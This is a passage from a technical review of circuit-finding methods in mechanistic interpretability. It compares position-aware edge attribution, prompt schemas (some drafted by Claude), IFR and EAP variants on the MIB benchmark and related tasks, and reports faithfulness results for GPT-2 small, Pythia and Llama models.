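All three rules take absolute values before combining examples, so the test does not cover cancellation between examples. Haklay and colleagues, crediting Kramár and colleagues (2024), note that this cancellation also occurs. An edge that scores 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half averages zero, although it matters on every prompt. This can happen even when prompts have identical layouts, and separating positions does not prevent it.

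### Circuits with separate positions

PEAP, the position-aware version of EAP from the previous section, scores each edge separately at each position, which makes the graph much larger. A twelve-token greater-than prompt has twelve copies of the 32,491 ordinary edges, or 389,892. Each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads also has three links (value, key and query) for each of the 78 pairs of source and receiving positions. These add 33,696, for a total of about 424,000 edges.

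Haklay and colleagues first tried the method on the greater-than task, where all prompts have the same length and layout. They used 500 examples to find circuits and another 500 to evaluate them, and kept only prompts that GPT-2 small answered with a valid year. They built the circuits with Hanna and colleagues' greedy search, modified so that it can move to an earlier position when it follows an attention edge.

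They measured faithfulness in two ways. Soft faithfulness is Wang and colleagues' ratio, which divides the circuit's performance by the full model's without subtracting a baseline. Hard faithfulness is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most likely next token.

Hard faithfulness is quite strict on this task. If the model's top answer is 47 and the circuit's is 52, the circuit fails on that prompt, although both give a year after 1741. On the Mary and John task, the circuit passes if "Mary" is its top token, however small the margin. Haklay and colleagues prefer the hard measure because it concerns what the model would output.

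On the greater-than task, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as merged circuits that had orders of magnitude more edges. Haklay and colleagues then tested two more tasks and a larger model, Llama-3-8B. The table gives the average size of each full graph and the approximate range of circuit sizes in the faithfulness curves.

| Task | Model | Edges in the full graph | Edges in the circuits |
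|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 424,000 | 32 to 131,000 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 593,000 | 32 to 131,000 |
| Mary and John | Llama-3-8B | 25.7 million | 2,000 to 8.4 million |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | 33.8 million | 2,000 to 8.4 million |

In all four cases, the position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes. The comparison excluded the greater-than task for Llama-3-8B because the model got none of the prompts right. It splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so prompts that end in two digits are very unlike its usual input.

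The Mary and John counterfactual prompts replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John", which forces every value and key edge from "Mary" to score zero. When all the names change, those edges can score highly, so the two kinds of prompt may lead to quite different circuits.

Part of the size advantage is expected. The finer graph allows every circuit that the merged graph does, so at equal size its best circuit can't be worse, as in the comparison of single heads with merged edges. If merged edges are counted once per position, each one adds twelve edges to a greater-than circuit, which could explain a saving of about one order of magnitude, but not several.

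The comparison also changes both the scores and the set of possible circuits, so it shows that separating positions helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from avoiding cancellation or overestimation. Researchers could measure that by keeping the merged graph, building circuits of equal size from each of the three rankings, and ablating the rest of the graph.

Winobias tests gender bias by giving a model sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them" and asking whom "she" refers to. On sentences like this, Llama-3-8B chose the stereotypical answer, "nurse", 64.8% of the time and the correct answer, "doctor", 34.5% of the time. Haklay and colleagues kept only the prompts the model got wrong, since they were looking for the source of the bias. They replaced ablated values with averages over sixteen examples covering both pronouns and both stereotypical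 and non-stereotypical pairings.

As edges were added, soft faithfulness first fell sharply, and circuits near the low point often gave the correct answer instead of the biased one. The biased answer returned as more edges were added. This pattern was stronger in the position-aware circuits. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers, so the balance between them depends on what else is in the circuit. A researcher who looked only at a circuit near the low point would have found a mechanism for the correct answer instead of the biased one.

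*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses PEAP on models that rate text. A rating may depend on comparing separate passages, such as a premise and a hypothesis, and a graph that merges positions has no edges between them. The paper scores each edge by its estimated effect on the model's expected rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities.

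### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

Unlike greater-than prompts, the prompts in most datasets don't line up token by token. For the Mary and John prompts, Wang and colleagues identified by hand five tokens that play the same role in every prompt: the two names, the word after the first "John", the second "John", and the last token.

Haklay and colleagues generalise this with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. Their schema for the Mary and John sentence has nine spans. Each name has its own span, while "to the store," and "gave a drink" are spans of several tokens. In the greater-than task, a schema could give the same label to "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another.

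The schema defines a smaller graph with one position per span. Let $D$ be the set of prompts, $e$ an edge in this smaller graph, and $f_S^x(e)$ the set of token-level edges that correspond to $e$ in prompt $x$. The pooled score is

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{e' \in f_S^x(e)} g_x(e') ,$$

where $g_x(e')$ is the PEAP score of a token-level edge. Suppose an edge scores 0.6 at "war" in one prompt, and 0.3 and 0.5 at the two words of "Black Plague" in another. The sums are 0.6 and 0.8, so the pooled score is 0.7. To test the circuit, Haklay and colleagues convert each chosen edge back into all its token-level edges. The number of edges therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and they report the average.

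The inner sum is signed, so positive and negative scores within a span can again cancel. If the scores at "Black Plague" were 0.5 and −0.4, they would add up to only 0.1. Overestimation can also return, because longer spans have more scores to add. A head's value links from the four tokens of "to the store," to the three tokens of "gave a drink" give twelve scores, whereas a link between two names gives one. Short spans reduce both problems but are harder to match across varied prompts.

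The spans also have to come in the same order in every prompt, because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. In half of the Mary and John templates, the name that answers the question comes second instead of first, so Haklay and colleagues treat the two orders as separate datasets. They could have combined them by putting both names in one span, but this would have mixed the signals from "Mary" and "John", which the task requires keeping separate.

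### Schemas made by a language model

Writing a schema takes knowledge of both the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues tried to automate it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Claude drafted one schema from each of three groups of five prompts, then merged the three into one. The process started again if Claude applied the merged schema correctly to fewer than 80% of those prompts. Claude also assigned the tokens of each new prompt to the schema's spans.

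In a second version, they told Claude which tokens mattered to the model under study. They multiplied each token's embedding by its gradient, took the length of the resulting vector, and passed these lengths through a softmax. They marked every token whose softmax score was above an equal share, and told Claude to give a token its own span if it was important in many examples.

The greater-than task shows why this helps. Without the marks, Claude put all four digits of the start year in one span. With them, it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human schema did. This separation matters because the answer depends on the last two digits. Circuits from the unmarked schema were less faithful at small sizes, though they did better at larger ones. Circuits from the marked schema did not differ significantly from those based on the human schema.

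Results on the other tasks were similar. For Mary and John prompts in GPT-2 small, Claude's schemas produced circuits about as faithful as the human schema did. In Llama-3-8B, Claude's schemas seemed slightly better in the main comparison, but the difference was not significant across repeated trials. On Winobias, the marks again helped, although circuits from the human schema generally needed fewer edges to reach the same faithfulness. Every type of schema did better than merging all positions.

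The automatic process was less reliable than these curves suggest. In the reported runs, Claude divided 92% to 100% of prompts validly, with the spans in order and each token in exactly one span. An annotator applying the same schemas agreed with 82% to 100% of Claude's span labels. But Haklay and colleagues had chosen the most valid of three runs each time, and in the worst run, only 48% of prompts were divided validly. The datasets were also highly regular, with fifteen templates for Mary and John prompts and one for greater-than, whereas ordinary text may have no shared order of spans.

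### Do rare and common words use different positions?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* checks whether merging positions had hidden a difference between its circuits. The 75 circuits, found in five Pythia models using rare words, common words or a mixture, shared many edges. But two circuits might use the same edge at different positions, and a merged graph can't show that.

In the copying task, the prompt contains five words and a target, then ten other words, then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target. The counterfactual prompt replaces only the repeated five words, so all scores at earlier positions are exactly zero.

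The researchers recomputed EAP-IG with one score per edge per position. For the edges shared by two circuits, they compared how each edge's attribution was spread over the last five positions, giving more weight to edges with more attribution. They did this first for circuits from different samples of the same frequency group, then for circuits from different groups.

| Model | Cosine, same group | Cosine, different groups | Share moved, same group | Share moved, different groups |
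|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.978 | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.990 | 0.987 | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.993 | 0.988 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.995 | 0.989 | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.994 | 0.990 | 3.2% | 4.7% |

The cosine is 1 when two profiles have the same shape. The share moved, or total variation, is the fraction of attribution that must change position to make the profiles match. It is easier to interpret because a single dominant position can keep the cosine high. For example, the profiles (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0.98, although 10% of the attribution is at a different position.

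Changing the frequency group therefore moved only one or two percentage points more attribution than drawing a new sample from the same group. The difference was unlikely to be chance, since randomly reassigning the group labels very rarely produced a gap in cosine that large (p = 0.0011 for the smallest model and 0.0001 for the others).

Adding the same signed scores over positions preserved 87% to 93% of the total absolute attribution, so 7% to 13% cancelled. This can't be compared directly with Haklay and colleagues' 17.1%, which is the share of edges that drop out of the top of a ranking. Modest cancellation could change the ranking a lot if it were concentrated in a few important edges.

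The researchers caution that the small difference in profiles is not evidence that the groups use different computations. They rescored the edges by position but did not search for new circuits with position-specific edges, or test whether such circuits would work on other frequency groups. For the three larger models, the original search had used only part of the data later used for rescoring. The researchers also couldn't distinguish a change in which edges a circuit uses from a change in the positions where it uses them, because signed scores can cancel when added over positions.

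The task also leaves little room for positional differences. Every prompt has the same layout, only five positions can have a non-zero score, and the last one holds 64% to 74% of the attribution. In the Mary and John task, the relevant heads act at several separate positions, so merging scores across positions could hide much more.

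## What the comparisons show

Ferrando and Voita checked IFR against circuits that other researchers had found by patching, and most of the heads matched. The later benchmark *MIB* instead ablated everything outside the circuit, and IFR did much worse. Both results can hold, because a matching set of heads is weak evidence that a circuit is faithful. *MIB* also tested a modified IFR, so its scores are weaker evidence about aggregation rules than they seem.

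### IFR and the patching circuits

Ferrando and Voita built IFR graphs for GPT-2 small at a threshold of 0.03 and counted how often each head was active. On the Mary and John prompts, the active heads were mostly those in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but several heads outside it were also active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita then subtracted each head's frequency on contrast prompts with three different names. This removed those extra heads, because they were about equally active on both kinds of prompt.

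Subtracting frequencies finds the heads whose activity is distinctive, and may miss others that the answer depends on. The previous-token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit were important on both kinds of prompt, so Ferrando and Voita conclude that they aren't specific to the task. But a head can do the same work on both prompts and still be necessary for the right answer. A previous-token head leaves a record just after the first "John", and an induction head at the second "John" uses this record to detect the repetition. The contrast prompt can contain the same record, but no later name matches it.

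It is also unclear how much overlap to expect by chance. A head counts as active if even one of its contributions is above the threshold, so a low enough threshold would make all 144 heads active, including all 26 in the known circuit. Ferrando and Voita ablated nothing in this comparison, so it can't show whether the routes reproduce the model's behaviour.

IFR's speed advantage is clearer. It takes 5 seconds, which is 96 times faster than the 8 minutes Conmy and colleagues reported for their search, though the hardware may have differed. EAP is now the more relevant comparison, and it needs only three passes through the model, so IFR can't be a hundred times faster than EAP.

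### IFR on the benchmark

*MIB* gives the most direct comparison between IFR and other methods. The table shows its CMD scores, where lower is better, except in the first column of numbers. That column shows the AUROC for a model that the benchmark's creators trained to do the Mary and John task with a circuit they had chosen. AUROC is the chance that a random edge inside the known circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and higher is better.

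| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | Mary and John, Gemma-2 | Mary and John, Llama-3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | 0.36 |
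| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
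| The same with averaged gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | 0.20 |

With the benchmark's ten sizes and trapezoidal rule, a distance of 0.75 is what a method gets if its circuits recover nothing until they include every edge. Random edges come close to this value everywhere, so even half of the model's edges, chosen at random, recover little or nothing.

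IFR's 0.42 on GPT-2 small is much better than that, but a method could get the same score and still fail completely on small circuits. For example, it would score 0.42 if it recovered none of the behaviour with up to 20% of the edges and 82% with half of them. IFR's actual curve may look different, but the score alone gives no reason to expect a faithful circuit with 1% or 2% of the edges.

The 0.83 on Llama-3.1 is stranger because it is worse than the score of a circuit that recovers nothing. Some of the circuits must have had a faithfulness below 0, where the wrong name scored higher relative to the right one than in the fully ablated model, or above 2, where the circuit far overshot the full model.

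IFR beat random edges in eight of the eleven combinations of model and task, but two of those leads were only 0.02 and 0.03. *MIB* describes IFR as significantly better than random in most cases, which is generous given these numbers. The paper's first version reported IFR scores of 0.28 on GPT-2 small and 0.84 on Llama-3.1. In both versions, IFR ranks between EAP with counterfactual values and random edges on GPT-2 small, and loses to random edges on Llama-3.1.

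On the known circuit, by contrast, IFR's AUROC of 0.71 equals that of EAP-IG with blended inputs, the method that did best overall on the behavioural tests. This AUROC measures how well the ranking of all edges matches the known circuit. A method can score well even if its top-ranked edges don't form a working route, whereas a small circuit can fail because one edge is missing. There is also reason to be cautious about these scores, because exact patching got 0.28, well below chance, and reversing its ranking would have given 0.72. Perhaps some necessary edges had negative scores and fell to the bottom of the list.

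Exact patching was also inconsistent on behaviour, scoring best on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task. *MIB* offers two explanations. The method is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when thousands are ablated together. But the learned mask accounts for many edges at once, and it wasn't the best method either.

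### How much of the gap aggregation can explain

The rule for combining heads can't explain IFR's poor scores, because the benchmark never used it. Each head is a separate node in the component graph, so the adapted formula in the benchmark's appendix has no sum over heads. It also has no residual term and no index for token position.

The running example shows how IFR can fail even when no heads are merged. Head 1's whole output has a proximity of 4, while head 2's, (−2, 2), has a proximity of 0. If the logit difference equals the second entry, head 2 supplies two of the three units in that difference. EAP with zero as the replacement would therefore rank head 2 first, while IFR would rank it last.

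EAP has two advantages over IFR. It uses a gradient from the output, and it uses a counterfactual prompt. EAP with average values helps to separate the two, because it keeps the gradient but replaces each component's output with an average instead of its value on the counterfactual prompt. The next table uses the row for that method to split the gap between EAP and IFR on the Mary and John task into two parts.

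| Model | Increase in distance from counterfactual to average values | Further increase from EAP with averages to IFR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.03 | 0.79 |

On GPT-2 small, two thirds of the gap appears in the first step, when averages replace EAP's counterfactual values. In the other three models, and in all seven remaining combinations of model and task, most of the gap appears in the second step, so the best-studied case is the exception. This split is rough because EAP with averages still compares the right answer with a wrong one, and the second step changes the whole scoring formula as well as removing the gradient.

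Part of the first step probably comes from an advantage built into the test. The benchmark ablates edges by giving them values from a counterfactual prompt, so a component that writes the same thing on both prompts doesn't need to be in the circuit. Generic heads often do this, but IFR still includes their edges. Subtracting IFR's scores on the counterfactual prompt would be a simple fix, but the benchmark doesn't include that variant.

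Aggregation over positions may matter too. For the Mary and John task, the benchmark's counterfactual prompt changes only the second "John", which is the tenth of the fourteen tokens in the standard sentence. The two runs are identical at the first nine positions, so EAP with counterfactual values gives every edge there a score of zero. IFR has no such filter, so if its adapted version treats all positions alike, nine of the fourteen contribute scores unrelated to the contrast under test. EAP also merges positions, so the damage would come from merging them without filtering out the irrelevant ones. One could measure it by computing IFR's scores only from the changed token onwards.

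The arithmetic result fits this explanation. Its counterfactual prompts replace both numbers, so more of the model's activations differ between the two runs, and IFR scored 0.22 on Llama-3.1 instead of 0.83. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and IFR scored 0.42 on GPT-2 small in the Mary and John task, with the same kind of counterfactual prompt as for Llama-3.1.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a scoring method can work without counterfactual prompts if it keeps the output signal. They use 100 prompts per task, with five rewordings of each, and compute how the task loss responds to small changes in the model's weights. They average these gradients over the rewordings. Within each layer's attention block, they then identify the directions the gradients share, using singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of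 vectors. A head scores highly if it contributes strongly to those shared directions and the gradients in its block consistently point the same way.

The ranking was tested by replacing the outputs of the top heads with counterfactual values and measuring how quickly the behaviour disappeared. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the ranking did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, and on four of them it did better than both within the first ten heads. On the Mary and John task, its top ten heads all came from Wang and colleagues' circuit, as did EAP-IG's.

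This experiment also shows how much the aggregation rule can matter. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the same gradients to their average squared length, the resulting ranking was close to random. They also scored each head by how consistently its gradients pointed in one direction, and on four of the six tasks this did as badly as random or worse over most of the range. All three versions used the same output signal, so that signal isn't enough on its own to produce a good ranking. However, these rules combine gradients over prompts and weights, not vectors over the heads of an edge. The experiment also involved ranking only 144 heads, which is much easier than choosing among 32,000 edges.

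This evidence suggests that IFR scores low outside GPT-2 small mainly because it lacks an output signal. The missing counterfactual also lowers its scores, and merged positions may lower them further. Better aggregation might improve IFR, but no way of combining proximities can recover which direction in the stream the output depends on.

### Combining whole methods

Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits in the 2025 shared task. None of the reported entries was a version of IFR. The results do bear on aggregation at another level, because Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores of several methods into one score per edge. Arad and colleagues describe three versions:

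- The parallel version averages the scores from EAP and the two forms of EAP-IG.
- The sequential version uses EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, which learns a mask over the edges.
- The hybrid version averages all four sets of scores, including those from the mask.

Mondorf and colleagues also tried a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum for the parallel version, but the plain average did best. The table compares the combinations with the methods they combine and with Nikankin and colleagues' improved edge selection. Higher CPR is better.

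| Method | CMD, Mary and John, GPT-2 small | CMD, Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, Mary and John, GPT-2 small | CPR, Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
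| Parallel | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

On the Mary and John task, the average of three methods had a higher CPR than any one alone, possibly because their errors partly cancel. On multiple choice, the average scored 0.79, close to the weakest method it included and far below the strongest, which scored 1.16. Averaging therefore does not prevent a poor method from lowering the score, although the hybrid version scored 1.19.

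The distances differ little between methods. On the Mary and John task, every entry except plain EAP on Qwen-2.5 is within 0.01 of the others, the smallest difference the table can show. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric. Mondorf and colleagues' combinations have results for only three of the eleven model and task pairs, and the organisers didn't compare running times. A method that runs three others and then trains a mask needs a larger improvement to be worth using.

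The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two methods. On multiple choice with Llama-3.1, attribution patching of whole components with averaged gradients had the highest CPR of any method, 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. But it did worse on distance, at 0.33 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. High CPR and high distance together suggest that the circuits found by attribution patching overshoot the full model.

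### Removing edges from single heads

Manvi and Tajreen tested edges between tokens, which none of these benchmark scores cover. They kept the heads separate and excluded self edges. Like IFR, their method needs only one run of the model and no counterfactual prompt. It starts at the last token and takes the fifteen highest-scoring incoming edges. It then moves to the tokens where those edges start and repeats the step, for up to four steps in all.

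They then repeated their removal test from the induction task, again rescaling the remaining attention. The table gives the average drop in logit difference over 100 Mary and John prompts per model.

| Model | Edges removed | Fall, selected edges | Fall, random edges | Prompts where random edges did at least as much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
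| Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

The standard sentence has fourteen tokens, which gives 91 pairs of different positions and 13,104 single-head edges in GPT-2 small. In a prompt of that length, 195 edges would be about 1.5% of the total. Scoring edges without access to the output had therefore identified a small set that the model uses.

Even if removing these edges harms performance, they may not be sufficient on their own. Suppose the set contained only the name movers' edges from "Mary" to the last position. Removing them would be very damaging, since the name could no longer reach that position by its usual route. But keeping only those edges would probably not be enough, because the name movers need a signal from the S-inhibition heads to attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Manvi and Tajreen didn't test whether the selected edges suffice on their own, and they don't claim to have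 found a complete circuit.

The fall of 5.30 in logit difference may also be too large to come only from losing the information about who is who, which should bring the difference to about zero. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on Wang and colleagues' sentences was 3.56. If it was similar on these prompts, the fall would leave the model preferring the wrong name by about 1.7 logits.

Rescaling the weights may explain the rest. Suppose a name mover gives 0.6 of its attention to "Mary", 0.1 to "John" and 0.3 to other tokens. Removing the edge from "Mary" and rescaling raises the weight on "John" to 0.25, so the head copies the wrong name two and a half times as strongly. Setting the edge's contribution to zero without rescaling would avoid this. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that other interventions might give different results.

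The random control has the same weakness as in the induction test, because the selected edges carry far more attention than the random ones. If harm grew in proportion to the attention removed, which it may not, the selected edges would need about 41 times as much attention as the random ones to explain the gap between 0.13 and 5.30 on GPT-2 small. Such a large ratio is not obviously impossible when the start-of-text token absorbs much of the attention and leaves most other edges close to zero.

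A fairer control would pair each selected edge with a random edge of similar weight in the same layer. Manvi and Tajreen expect this control to shrink the gap, but they haven't measured by how much.
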